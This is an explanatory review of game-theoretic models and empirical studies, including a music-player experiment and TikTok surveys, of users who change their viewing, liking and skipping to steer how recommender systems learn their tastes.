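# Game-theoretic models of users who anticipate how a recommender learns from them

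## Watching now, being recommended later: the basic trade-off

A recommender system is software that chooses which films, songs, posts or products a person will see next from a stock too large for anyone to look through. Streaming services, online shops and social networks depend on them. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, cite a 2015 study according to which recommendations accounted for 80 percent of the hours streamed on Netflix. Few people will fill in a questionnaire about their tastes, so the system infers them from what each person plays, finishes, skips and likes, and selects the next items accordingly.

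Many users know or suspect this, so they treat a choice about one video as a choice about later ones too. Someone may skip a clip they would have enjoyed because they do not want a week of similar clips, or sit through a dull one to keep getting others like it. Researchers in computer science and economics have modeled this behavior with game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one party's choice depends on what another party, here a user or a platform, chooses. They study how far users' behavior departs from their tastes, who gains or loses as a result, and whether a platform can recommend in a way that gives users no reason to act this way.

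### What the platform observes

Researchers usually divide the evidence of a user's preferences into explicit and implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is direct input that states a preference, such as a rating or a press of a "Not interested" button. Implicit feedback is any other interaction from which the system can infer a preference, such as opening, saving or swiping past a post, or the time spent on it (dwell time). Researchers disagree about how to classify likes. Haupt and colleagues count likes, comments and shares as explicit. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with 34 users of Chinese platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, classes likes and follows as implicit, on the grounds that people mostly use them to show appreciation rather than to instruct the system.

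The distinction matters little for ranking, because the software can predict every kind of reaction. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the code that the social network X released in January 2026 estimates the probability of 15 different reactions to each candidate post, including likes, replies, follows and time spent on the post, as well as blocks, mutes and "not interested" responses. It then combines these probabilities into a weighted score. An earlier release, from when the network was still Twitter, already put considerable weight on predicted negative feedback. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* concluded from this that users can improve their feeds by spending a little time teaching the algorithm what they do not want.

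Anyone who takes that advice is acting to influence later recommendations. Li and colleagues found enough of this behavior to add a category, *intentional implicit feedback*, for actions people take knowing that the platform may treat them as signs of interest. The platform records the same swipe whether the user is trying to steer the feed or is just bored.

Most recommenders assume exogeneity, meaning that a person's reaction to an item depends on the item and the person, not on the algorithm that chose the item. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, illustrate this with a skipped video on YouTube. If the assumption holds, the user would have skipped that video whichever algorithm had served it, so YouTube can attribute the skip to taste and recommend accordingly. Clicks can still be an imperfect measure of enjoyment, since people click by accident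 and out of habit, as long as that noise stays the same when the algorithm changes. The assumption fails when someone skips the video *because* of what they think YouTube will do with a view.

A platform that notices the problem may look for a signal that users control less deliberately. Cen and colleagues imagine that Facebook finds people rationing their likes and switches to dwell time. Users who learn of the switch can then ration their dwell time too, so the platform has the same problem again, and it and its users trust each other less.

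### The terms of the game

A few standard terms recur in the models. *Utility* is a number measuring how good an outcome is for a player. For a viewer, it is roughly the enjoyment of an item minus any trouble it causes. *Discounting* means multiplying later utility by a factor below one, because people care less about next week than about now or are unsure they will still be on the platform. A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the most utility, given what the other player does.

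*Commitment* means that a player fixes a rule in advance and cannot revise it after seeing how others respond. In a *Stackelberg game*, one player commits to a rule first, anticipating how the other will respond after observing it. In recommendation, the platform announces how it will turn behavior into recommendations, and the user then decides how to behave. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry use this order of moves, as do Haupt and colleagues.

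The order is an idealization for both users and platforms. Real users have only a rough idea of the rule, and Cen and colleagues concede that full knowledge is a strong assumption. Platforms don't strictly commit to a rule either, since they often change the weights in their ranking formulas, as the Knight First Amendment Institute observed. Commitment is still a reasonable first approximation where the broad logic of a feed (more of what you watch, less of what you skip) lasts longer than the particular weights.

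In a *signalling game*, one party knows something that the other tries to infer from the first party's actions. Here, the user knows their own tastes, and what they play is the signal. The signal is noisy because a person may intend to watch half the football clips that come up but end up watching more. Much of the economic literature on signalling concerns parties with opposed interests, such as a seller who wants to pass off bad goods as good. Haupt and colleagues instead assume that the user and the platform want the same thing, so a conflict between them cannot be the cause of any distortion in the model.

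### The myopic and the strategic policy

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) gives the definitions that most clearly separate a user who ignores the future from one who plans for it. The user and the platform interact T times. At step t, the platform recommends an item Zₜ and the user responds with a behavior Bₜ, which can combine several actions, such as "listen for 50 seconds and press like". The user then receives utility U(Bₜ, Zₜ). A policy π is a rule, possibly randomized, that gives the user's behavior for every item the platform might recommend.

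The *myopic* policy (Cen and colleagues call it naive) picks whatever is best for the item at hand:

π-myopic(Zₜ) = argmax over B of U(B, Zₜ)

Here "argmax" means the behavior that makes the expression largest. The formula includes neither the algorithm nor the number of steps, so a myopic user automatically satisfies the exogeneity assumption.

A *strategic* user has a belief about the algorithm, written A, which turns the history of items and behaviors so far into the next recommendation. The strategic policy maximizes expected utility over the whole run:

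π-strategic = argmax over π of E[ ∑ₜ U(Bₜ, Zₜ) ], with t running from 1 to T

The expectation E averages over the histories that the policy π and the believed algorithm A would produce together. Changing π changes the user's behavior, which changes what A recommends and the later terms in the sum. The *distortion* is the difference between what this user does and what the same user would do under the myopic policy.

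When T = 1, the two policies coincide. The sum has a single term, U(B₁, Z₁), and the platform chooses Z₁ before the user acts. The user's behavior can't affect which item arrives, so the best plan is to choose the best behavior for each possible item, which is the myopic rule. The same is true at the last step of a longer run if the user can take the history into account, because there are no later recommendations to influence.

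Under this definition, the belief A can be wrong. A user who mistakenly thinks an app listens to conversations, and so talks loudly about hiking near the phone, is as strategic as one who has read the source code. Changing A or T may change the strategic policy but not the myopic one, so an experimenter can vary them to distinguish the two. Cen and colleagues did this with a music player built for the purpose.

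The formula also can't represent a taste for variety, in which a tenth cat video is worth less than the first, because it adds up the utility of each item separately. This omission matters, since 18 of the 34 people whom Li and colleagues interviewed had acted to make their feeds more diverse. Cen and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest defining utility over whole sequences instead. This would keep the logic of the definition but make the calculations harder.

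### One clip

For example, a person might come across a clip that is worth 1 to them now. If they skip it, the next five items will be worth 0.7 each. If they watch it, the platform will infer an interest in content they enjoy only in small amounts, and the next five items will be worth 0.4 each.

| Choice | Now | Five later items | Total, future at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 1 | 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 | 3.0 |
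| Skip | 0 | 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 | 3.5 |

A myopic user watches, because watching gives 1 now and skipping gives 0. A strategic user who values later items as highly as the present one skips, because watching gives a total of 3.0 and skipping gives 3.5. Watching gains 1 now but loses 5 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 1.5 later. If the user gives the future a weight w between 0 and 1, skipping is better when 1.5w > 1, or w > 2/3.

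The length of the run matters in the same way. With three affected items, the loss at full weight is 0.9 and watching is better; with four, it is 1.2 and skipping is better. The person's confidence that watching will change the feed also matters. If they give it a probability p, the expected loss is 1.5 × p × w, and skipping is better only when p × w exceeds two thirds. Someone who is 80 percent sure and weights the future at 0.8 gets a product of 0.64, so they watch the clip after all.

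What the person believes the platform records can matter more than any of these numbers, and two people with identical tastes can leave quite different records if their beliefs differ. If someone thinks the platform learns only from likes, they can watch the clip, withhold the like and collect 1 + 3.5 = 4.5. They distort their likes instead of their viewing, without lowering their payoff. Cen and colleagues make the same observation about a user who enjoys cat videos but does not want a feed full of them. If the user believes Instagram tracks dwell time, they cut the video short. If they believe it tracks only likes and comments, they watch to the end without leaving either.

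A user may also play a clip they dislike to improve later recommendations. Playing a clip with a value of −1 is worthwhile if it raises the value of five later items from 0.4 to 0.7 each and the user's weight on the future is above two thirds. Strategic users therefore produce false positives as well as false negatives, and a platform cannot correct for both by treating every skip as weaker evidence of dislike.

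A single weight on the future is a simplification. More commonly, each further step into the future is discounted by another factor d, so the five later items count for d, d², and so on up to d⁵. Skipping is then the better choice when d is above roughly 0.87. At d = 0.9 it is only slightly better, because watching brings a discounted loss of about 1.11 against a present gain of 1. But if the platform waited for one more item before acting on the view, the loss would fall to just under 1 and the same person would watch. In this model, a platform could remove distortion just by learning slowly.

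Cen, Ilyas and Mądry doubt that people reason this way. They think users consider how a platform will use their data but pay little attention to when. Their model has the user maximize a limiting payoff, which is the average payoff once the platform's beliefs about the user have settled. A single skipped clip doesn't affect this average, and neither does a delay in the platform's learning. The average depends on the user's habit of skipping clips of that kind and the feed that habit sustains. Which model is more accurate is an empirical question. A discounted sum seems to better describe someone who wants to fix this evening's feed, while a limiting payoff seems to better describe someone who has kept an account "clean" for years.

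Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, expect that users mostly won't bother with such planning, because they have limited powers of calculation and will rarely think through the full consequences of a choice. *Recommender Ecosystems*, a shorter version of the same argument, says that strategic reporting by users "may be rare". They would be right in the example if the effort of working out the consequences and resisting the clip lowered the person's payoff by 0.5. Skipping would then be worthwhile only if 1.5w exceeded 1.5, which is impossible because w is at most 1. But steering a feed can take little effort, as the withheld like shows, and a rule of thumb such as "never click on celebrity news" removes the need to calculate.

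Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "strategic". Boutilier and colleagues reserve the word for actions that anticipate the reactions of another agent with its own aims. By their definition, a listener who plays a track they do not much like to get more by the same artist is merely planning, as long as the listener believes the recommender is a fixed mechanism or is on the listener's side. The listener would be acting strategically if they thought the service was pushing certain songs regardless of taste and acted to thwart it. The definition used by Cen and colleagues covers both cases, since the listener in each weighs present enjoyment against the effect on later recommendations. This wider definition is more useful for assessing the quality of the platform's data, because in both cases the platform records a play that does not reflect enjoyment of the track.

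### Behavior that resembles distortion

People also withhold clicks for reasons unrelated to later recommendations, such as privacy. Someone who doesn't want a company to know about an illness may avoid looking it up, and would do so even if the feed could never change. Withholding a click is strategic only if the person would have clicked had the feed been fixed. A shop worker in the survey by Haupt and colleagues never looks up videos about retail. This looks like concealment, but it is strategic because the reason given is not wanting to see work in their free time. Among the 34 people Li and colleagues interviewed, only two reported acting to protect their privacy, though many more disliked the platforms' monitoring. Both switched personalization off, which withdraws the signal the recommender learns from instead of shaping it.

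Clicks can also mislead because of a conflict within the user. Someone may open gossip videos on impulse but, on reflection, prefer a feed without them. Their clicks are then a poor guide to what they want, even if they never thought about the algorithm. Cen and colleagues distinguish this from the case they study, in which the user has one stable utility function and departs from their tastes in order to communicate with the algorithm. Both can occur in the same person, such as someone who skips gossip videos today to avoid being tempted by more of them tomorrow. Other researchers have modeled the inner conflict itself as a game.

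*Strategic classification* is closer in its mathematics. It is the study of learning systems that make decisions about people who can change the information on which the decision rests. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, set out the standard form. A person has features x, such as the entries in a loan application, and a classifier h gives +1 for approval or −1 for refusal. Changing the features from x to x′ costs c(x, x′). The person submits

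Δ(x) = argmax over x′ of [ h(x′) − c(x, x′) ]

Approval raises the first term by 2, so a rejected applicant will change the application whenever some change that secures approval costs less than 2. Applicants want approval whether or not they can repay, so to be accurate the lender must find a classifier that still separates good borrowers from bad after applicants have adjusted their applications.

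A user of a recommender has no general interest in a yes. A prediction that they will love horror films does them no good if they hate horror films. Levanon and Rosenfeld therefore work out an aligned case, in which people alter their features in order to be predicted *correctly*. In the simplest version each person has an estimate ỹ of their own true label, possibly a mistaken one, and chooses

Δ(x, ỹ) = argmax over x′ of [ 1{h(x′) = ỹ} − ½c(x, x′) ]

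where the first term is 1 if the prediction matches the person's estimate and 0 if it does not. A second version is built to resemble recommendation. The person remembers a few items they have already tried, and adjusts their profile until the system would have been right about as many of those as possible, allowing for the cost of the changes. Levanon and Rosenfeld call a task incentive-aligned when some classifier does at least as well on the altered features as the best classifier does on the unaltered ones.

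This reverses the usual advice about secrecy. A lender may have reason to hide its formula, but a system whose incentives align with its users' does best to explain its own, so that their adjustments have the intended effect. This alignment depends on people knowing themselves fairly well, because someone who is wrong about their own label will put effort into being misclassified, and the system would have to undo the error. Levanon and Rosenfeld's experiment on recommendation used real fashion data but simulated the users' responses, so it shows that the learning method can work, not that people behave this way.

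Cen and colleagues place their model nearer to the aligned case than to the loan application, but point to a difference in timing. In strategic classification, the system learns a classifier, people respond to it once, and the system makes a decision. In recommendation, each response becomes training data for the next round, which is why users respond strategically. In the one-clip example, the person's skip improves the platform's choice of the next five items but leaves a false record of whether they enjoyed the clip. Anyone who later uses that skip to judge whether people enjoy the clip will get the wrong answer.

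## Evidence that people shape their own recommendations

To isolate strategic behavior, a researcher has to keep the recommended items the same and change only what people believe about the system. Researchers cannot tell from a platform's logs alone how many users are strategic, because the logs do not record why someone skipped a video. Comparing behavior before and after a change of algorithm is not enough either, because the new algorithm recommends different items, and people may react differently to those even if they never think about future recommendations.

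In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen and colleagues used their music player to test whether people behave strategically toward a recommender. As far as they knew, this was the first such experiment. Most of the other evidence comes from surveys and interviews in which people describe how they manage their feeds. A few recent studies of platform data help show whether those people understand the algorithms correctly.

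### The music-player experiment

Cen and colleagues recruited 750 people through CloudResearch Connect, an online service that finds participants for research. They excluded 28 who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behavior was more than four standard deviations from the average, which left 657. Of these, 45 percent were 35 or younger, and 70 percent used Spotify or a similar service at least a few times a week.

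Each participant listened to music in two five-minute sessions. They could like, dislike, skip or restart a song, or jump to another point in it. The player chose songs at random from 196 taken from the iTunes charts for 16 genres, so participants' actions did not affect which song came next. If the player had personalized the songs, the groups would soon have heard different music, and the researchers could not have separated reactions to the instructions from reactions to the songs.

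At the start, the researchers told half the participants that the study was testing a music discovery algorithm, which would learn their tastes and then recommend songs for them to evaluate. They told the other half that the study was about what music the general population likes, and promised no recommendations. In the first session, a warm-up, they asked everyone to use the player as they would use Spotify or Pandora. Before the second session, they randomly divided the participants into three groups. They gave the first group the warm-up instruction again. They told the second that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and the third that it would give more weight to the time they spent on each song.

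These two factors correspond to A and T in the definition of a strategic user. The instruction about likes or listening time changes A, the algorithm participants believe is in use. The promise of recommendations lengthens T, the number of steps they plan over, by adding a later stage that depends on what they do now. If everyone were myopic, behavior would be the same in all six combinations, apart from chance. The researchers needed both factors because an instruction saying that likes count might lead someone to press "like" more often just by drawing attention to the button.

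### How the participants responded

In the second session, participants told that likes count liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told that listening time counts. Cen and colleagues describe this as 80 percent more in their results and as 1.9 times as many in their abstract. The table gives the main effects on the number of actions per session. Each 95 percent interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with no adjustment for multiple comparisons.

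| Comparison | Action | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told that likes count, against told nothing | Likes and dislikes | +2.9 | 1.5 to 4.3 |
| Told that listening time counts, against told nothing | Likes and dislikes | −3.0 | −4.4 to −1.6 |
| Promised recommendations, against not | Likes and dislikes | +3.6 | 2.2 to 5.0 |
| Promised recommendations, against not | Skips within five seconds | +3.0 | 1.1 to 4.9 |
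| Promised recommendations, against not | Other clicks on the player | +6.9 | 1.8 to 12.0 |

People told about listening time gave fewer likes, even though their instruction did not mention likes. This suggests that the comparison group, who were using the player as they would use Spotify, pressed the like and dislike buttons partly because they assumed that such services learn from them. Some people stopped pressing them when told that the algorithm used listening time instead. In the group told about listening time, 23 percent liked or disliked at most one song, compared with 15 percent of those told nothing and 4 percent of those told that likes count.

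The promise of recommendations also led participants to spend roughly a fifth less time on each song (p = .006). One in five of those promised recommendations averaged less than ten seconds a song, compared with 11 percent of the others. Cen and colleagues think these participants moved through songs quickly to give the algorithm more feedback, instead of staying with the ones they enjoyed.

The instructions had no clear effect on listening time. Cen and colleagues had expected that people who were told that listening time counts would exaggerate their preferences by staying longer on songs they wanted more of and leaving the others sooner, which would make their listening times more varied. The variation increased in this group and decreased among people told that likes count, but neither effect was significant at the 5 percent level after correction for multiple comparisons.

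The listening times are more relevant to the models than the likes, because cutting a song short can mean giving up some enjoyment now, while participants could press "like" more often without giving anything up. But the experiment did not measure enjoyment separately, so it cannot show how many of the songs people cut short were ones they liked.

Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that the instructions had a larger effect on people who were promised recommendations than on people who were not, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference. This result does not fit the definition of a strategic user well, because someone who expects no recommendations has no later feed to improve and so no reason to care what the algorithm tracks. The researchers suggest that people who steer their feeds at home may have done so in the study out of habit. Such a habit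 may well start as planning, but someone who follows it where it can bring no benefit is not maximizing the sum in the definition. Some participants may also have assumed that the player was adapting as they listened.

The subgroup comparisons are less reliable than the main results. Cen and colleagues had planned to compare people under 25 with everyone else, but only 72 participants were that young, so they divided the sample at 35. They had also planned to look at TikTok users separately, but they left the question about TikTok use out of the survey by mistake and used how often participants streamed music instead.

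The promise of recommendations added 4.4 likes and dislikes among older participants and 2.7 among younger ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Younger participants did more of their steering by skipping. The promise added 5.6 fast skips for them and 1.3 for older participants, a gap of 4.4 with an interval of 0.4 to 8.4. Among frequent users of music services, it added 4.7 likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 among infrequent users, a gap of 3.1 with an interval of 0.2 to 6.0. This is consistent with people steering more when they have more to gain from good recommendations, though frequent users may also just be more used to the buttons.

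### Were participants trying to please the researchers?

People in experiments sometimes do what they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. A participant who hears that the algorithm uses likes may press "like" to be helpful, without thinking about how this will affect later songs.

Cen and colleagues reply that a demand effect cannot easily explain what happened when participants were promised recommendations. Each participant saw only one description of the study, so they would have had trouble guessing what the researchers were comparing, and the description contained no instruction to behave differently. The promise still increased likes, fast skips and clicks on parts of the player that were not mentioned in any instruction. Cen and colleagues add that people told about listening time changed their use of likes without being prompted, and that younger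 and older participants steered in different ways, which would not be expected from a demand effect. They also cite the change in the variation of listening times among people told that likes count, but this is one of the effects that were not significant after correction.

The argument from the promise is the most convincing, but it does not fully answer the objection, because the two descriptions of the study differed in more than the time horizon. People helping to test an algorithm may try harder to give it information than people helping to find out what the public likes, even if they do not care which songs they get at the end. The argument from age is weaker, because only the difference in fast skips was significant, and people of different ages may also try to help in different ways. Cen and colleagues claim only to have ruled out demand effects as the main explanation, which is about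 as much as their evidence supports.

### What participants said about themselves

After the sessions, 53 percent of participants said they had probably or definitely changed how they interacted with the songs from one session to the next. People who denied it or were unsure responded to the instructions about as much as those who reported a change. If people can steer their recommendations without noticing, surveys will miss some of this behavior.

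Cen and colleagues also asked whether participants ever try to "talk" to the algorithms they use in daily life or "hide" things from them. They had ChatGPT classify the written answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classified 47 percent of the answers as definite strategic behavior, 28 percent as none and 25 percent as unclear. The 47 percent figure is rough, because its standard deviation across sessions was 19 percentage points, so a single session could easily have produced a third or two thirds. The question also gave examples of such behavior, which may have encouraged people to say yes.

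The individual answers are more informative than the total. One participant hated a Blink-182 song that came up during the study but gave it a thumbs-up, hoping to hear more punk. This is the false positive that the one-clip example predicts. Others keep several YouTube accounts or open links in a private window, so that they can watch a video out of passing interest without affecting their recommendations.

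### The TikTok survey

Haupt and colleagues surveyed TikTok users in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, in December 2022 and January 2023. They received 118 responses and analyzed the 100 complete ones. They never used the word "strategize" in the survey and let participants answer most questions in their own words.

About 60 percent of respondents said they did something to curate their feeds. When asked how, 21 percent said they made sure to watch the kind of content they wanted more of, and 17 percent said they gave explicit feedback such as likes and follows. Much of this is not distortion, since a myopic user also watches what they enjoy and may press "like" on it. Other answers are closer to what the models describe. One person watched every video from the "correct" categories to the end, interesting or not, and skipped the "wrong"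 ones. When the feed became too dark, another pressed "like" on animal videos and comedy they didn't enjoy.

The survey also asked whether people would behave differently if TikTok offered a private mode that kept no record of what they watched. Someone who avoids certain videos to keep similar ones out of their feed could then watch them without affecting their recommendations. Fifty-nine people expected no change, and 14 said they did not want to lose personalization. Twenty-eight said they would watch a wider range of content. Nine of these mentioned videos that would otherwise clog their feeds, and another nine wanted to explore new topics. Haupt and colleagues connect both reasons to strategic behavior. The remaining ten would watch things they did not want to be associated with, such as embarrassing or risky content, which may have more to do with privacy.

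Around 60 percent curate their recommendations, but only 18 percent gave a reason related to recommendations for watching differently in private. These figures are compatible because the private-mode question mainly identifies people who avoid videos they would enjoy. Someone who steers recommendations by liking and rewatching favorites has no reason to watch differently in private. If these answers are typical, people more often add signals of interest than give up videos they like.

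A sample of 100 is too small to measure these shares precisely. Even if it were random, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 50 to 69 percent for the 60 percent figure and about 12 to 27 percent for the 18 percent figure. The sample was not random, and it was older than TikTok's users generally, with about half of the participants between 40 and 69 and more than 40 percent in their thirties. The order of the questions may also have raised the numbers, because Haupt and colleagues asked people to explain why TikTok showed them certain videos before asking about curation, partly to get them thinking about how their own actions shaped the feed. The survey is good evidence that ordinary users do these things and how they do them, but it doesn't establish what share of TikTok's users do.

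The survey's last questions were about how people think the algorithm connects different kinds of content. Participants chose from a short list what they would watch to get more sports or less make-up. Most chose beard-cutting and weight-loss videos to get more sports, and American football and weightlifting to get less make-up. More than half explained their choices by the gender they associated with the content, and only about 10 percent by similarity between the videos. Participants seem to think the platform sorts people into types, as it does in the model that Haupt and colleagues built on the survey.

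Some users also try to affect what other people see. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had engaged with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds. Cen and colleagues' definition excludes this motive because it covers only users' efforts to shape their own recommendations.

### Are users right about the algorithm?

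Researchers call people's informal explanations of how a system works *folk theories*. Klug and colleagues (2021) studied those of TikTok users. According to Li and colleagues, they found that users often assume that engagement with a video, the time of posting and the accumulation of hashtags influence what the algorithm recommends. According to Haupt and colleagues, Simpson and colleagues (2022) asked whether LGBTQ+ users of TikTok can get the algorithm to represent particular parts of their identity.

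Li and colleagues' interviews show that folk theories depend heavily on the app. To send a signal, 20 of their 34 participants had ignored or swiped past posts, 19 had run searches and 14 had clicked on posts. Only two had used likes to do so, although likes were the favored tool in the music-player experiment. Twelve had stopped using an app for a while or moved to another, and one described this as letting the system "cool down".

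Their participants also disagreed about how quickly the platforms learn. Two thought steering takes persistence. One of them believed that a platform reduces unwanted content gradually to test whether the user notices, so removing it takes repeated feedback. The other had moved on to a new anime series and searched for it, but the feed was still full of the old one.

Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025), in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, checked beliefs of this kind against TikTok's recommendations. They collected viewing histories donated by users, covering 2.65 million videos, and watched 68 people browse in ten-minute sessions. They compared videos by content instead of hashtags, using an AI model that turns each video's picture and sound into numbers. Recommendations did not reflect what users had just done, contrary to the common theory that the feed responds immediately, but feeds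 did become more individual over longer periods.

When a platform learns with a delay, watching a clip can be a better choice than skipping it, as in the one-clip example. Users who think the feed responds immediately may therefore give up more enjoyment than they would if they knew how slowly it learns. They may also wrongly attribute a change in the feed to their last swipe.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomized field experiment on a temporary campaign that a platform ran for a social purpose. The campaign changed what users engaged with, and the recommender learned from this and shifted their feeds toward different categories of content. The effect on engagement outlasted the campaign, and the platform unintentionally became more engaging. The experiment did not test whether users were trying to steer their feeds, but it supports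 strategic users' belief that changing their behavior now can alter their feeds well into the future.

### What the models still have to assume

Together, these studies support the models' assumptions that many users know recommenders learn from them and that some act with later recommendations in mind. The music-player experiment is some evidence against Boutilier and colleagues' expectation that strategic reporting would be rare, but its average effects cannot show how many participants were strategic. Most of the methods people describe, such as a like, a quick swipe or a private window, also take little effort or planning. The evidence is therefore compatible with Boutilier and colleagues' view that users rarely work out the full consequences of a choice.

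The models often also assume that users know the platform's rule. The experiment could not test this because the researchers told participants which signals the algorithm used, which real platforms seldom do. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that real users respond to their folk theory of the algorithm, not to the algorithm itself. The TikTok data suggest that at least one popular folk theory is wrong.

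These studies also don't test whether users and platforms reach an equilibrium, in which each side's behavior is the best response to the other's. The music player chose songs at random, which kept the experiment clean but meant that the player never responded to its listeners. A test would need a recommender that keeps learning from its users and enough time for them to discover how it reacts.

These studies also did not measure how much enjoyment people gave up by steering their recommendations, or whether steering improved their later recommendations. Cen and colleagues leave the second question to future work. Any amount by which a model implies strategic behavior makes users worse off comes from the payoffs the modelers chose.

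## When a platform sorts users into groups: distortion in equilibrium

Many respondents to the TikTok survey thought that the platform sorts people into types. Haupt and colleagues modeled such a platform. The platform compares a new user's viewing record with those typical of different groups, then serves the content preferred by the group the user most likely belongs to. Users know this and choose what to watch with the classification in mind. Since the platform and its users want the same thing, any harm in the model comes from the difficulty of communicating tastes.

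### The three phases

The model has several types of content, such as sport, animal videos and celebrity news. A user's tastes are a list θ, where θⱼ is the probability that the user enjoys an item of type j. For example, a user with 0.9 for animal videos enjoys nine in ten of them.

The platform first commits to a recommendation policy g, which assigns a type of content to every possible viewing record. Users learn the policy before they act.

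Next, in the cold start, the platform shows varied content to a user it knows nothing about. The user chooses a *consumption plan* a, the share of each type of item they intend to watch. Their actual viewing depends partly on chance, and the platform sees only the resulting counts q. In Haupt and colleagues' illustration, a user plans to watch 30 percent of the football, 50 percent of the dog videos and 10 percent of the Kardashian clips, and ends up with 10, 50 and 3 views.

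In the recommendation phase, the platform serves the type of content that the policy assigns to this record (animal videos in the illustration), and the user watches what they enjoy. Their behavior no longer affects what the platform serves, so they have a reason to distort it only during the cold start. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that real platforms keep learning, and say they separated the phases to make the incentives easier to see.

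The user and the platform receive the same total payoff, which is the sum of the payoffs from the two later phases. All users with the same tastes follow the same plan. Each user is too small a part of the population to change the policy alone, so a group can be stuck with a policy that its members would change if they acted together.

### A platform that anticipates distortion and one that does not

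In the Stackelberg equilibrium, the platform chooses the policy with the highest expected payoff, given that users will respond to it in their own best interest:

g* = argmax over g of E[ u(q, g(q), a*; θ) ], where a* is the user's best response to g

To solve this problem, the platform has to know how tastes are distributed in the population.

In the naive platform equilibrium, the platform assumes that users are myopic, but they are in fact strategic. The equilibrium requires three conditions. First, the platform's policy is the best one for the population it thinks it has. Second, users respond to that policy as well as they can. Third, the platform's beliefs about the population, combined with its assumption that everyone is myopic, predict exactly the viewing records that strategic users produce. Because of the third condition, nothing in the platform's cold-start data gives it a reason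 to question the assumption. For example, if a group of users avoids a type of content they like, the platform concludes that they dislike it.

Haupt and colleagues show that average payoffs are at least as high in the Stackelberg equilibrium as in the naive one. A platform that foresees users' responses could always commit to the naive platform's policy and get the same result, so it chooses a different policy only if it does better. But the comparison is of limited practical use, because most of a platform's information about tastes comes from the behavior that users may be distorting.

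### The payoff from watching

To calculate equilibria, Haupt and colleagues give the cold start a specific form. An item the user watches and enjoys is worth 1, one they watch without enjoying is worth −1, and one they skip is worth 0.

Suppose a user enjoys a share θ of some type of content and plans to watch a share a. If a is no larger than θ, they can watch only items they enjoy, for a payoff of a per item shown. If a is larger, they watch everything they enjoy and also a share a − θ that they do not, for a payoff of θ − (a − θ) = 2θ − a. The expression 2 min{θ, a} − a covers both cases. If type j makes up a share pⱼ of what the platform shows, the expected payoff for the whole cold start is

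∑ⱼ pⱼ(2 min{θⱼ, aⱼ} − aⱼ)

For each type, this rises at a constant rate until a reaches θ, then falls at the same rate. A myopic user therefore chooses a = θ, and the naive platform takes every plan to be an accurate list of the user's tastes. If someone enjoys 90 percent of a type that makes up a third of the feed, watching exactly that 90 percent brings 0.3, watching all of it brings about 0.27, and watching none of it brings 0. The formula assumes that people can tell before watching whether they will enjoy an item, which is easier with a familiar series than with an unfamiliar clip.

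The number of views of each type follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often an event happens when it has many chances to happen and is unlikely each time. The average number of views of type j is pⱼaⱼ, and the probability of no views of that type is exp(−pⱼaⱼ). Haupt and colleagues derive this by assuming that users do not remember their earlier choices, and so plan how often to watch each type instead of adjusting as they go.

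If the platform then serves type x, the user receives θₓ in every later round. With a discount factor of δ per round, the later rounds together are worth Wθₓ, with

W = δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ)

The entire cold start counts as a single round. W can be larger than 1 because it adds up all the rounds that follow. At δ = 0.65, W is about 1.86.

### Why patient users do not stay myopic

Haupt and colleagues prove that users who care enough about the future will not all remain myopic. The theorem has three conditions. The platform's best policy must serve at least two types of content, since otherwise behavior could not affect recommendations. No user may be exactly indifferent between the types it serves. And every taste must lie strictly between 0 and 1, so that users have room to watch either less or more than they enjoy. The proof is by contradiction:

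1. Suppose every user is myopic. For each record, the platform serves the type with the highest expected enjoyment. The weight W multiplies the enjoyment of all types equally, so this policy does not depend on δ.
2. Take a user who would be more likely to get their favorite content if they stopped watching type j. Let C be the resulting increase in expected enjoyment per later round. C is positive and does not depend on δ either.
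3. By stopping, the user gives up the enjoyment of type j during the cold start. This is pⱼθⱼ, which is at most θⱼ.
4. The gain over all later rounds is Cδ/(1 − δ). It exceeds θⱼ whenever δ > θⱼ/(C + θⱼ).
5. This threshold is below 1, so a sufficiently patient user departs from the myopic plan, and myopic play by everyone is not an equilibrium.

For example, suppose a user enjoys 90 percent of mainstream content, and avoiding it would raise their expected enjoyment by 0.1 in each later round. The formula gives a threshold for δ of 0.9/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.9. If mainstream content is only a third of the cold start, the user gives up 0.3 instead of 0.9 and distorts at any δ above 0.3/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.75.

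The proof covers a user who gains by watching less. Others may gain by watching more, for instance when the platform gives people with blank records a compromise that is nobody's favorite. These users face a similar comparison, but they weigh the gain against the annoyance of sitting through items they do not enjoy.

The theorem does not imply that every user distorts or that the distortion is large. The threshold could also be so close to 1 that no real person is patient enough to reach it. Finding out who distorts, and who is made worse off by it, requires solving particular cases.

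### A majority and a minority with shared tastes

In Haupt and colleagues' main example, majority users like majority content, minority users like minority content, and both groups like mainstream content. Haupt and colleagues conclude that minority users will avoid mainstream content altogether and watch all the minority content they see, including items they do not enjoy.

The example contains errors, including a reversed sign in the formula for the size of the minority, so the result is always above one half. For instance, if both groups enjoy 90 percent of mainstream content, the formula gives a "minority" of 57 percent of users, when the correct figure is 43 percent.

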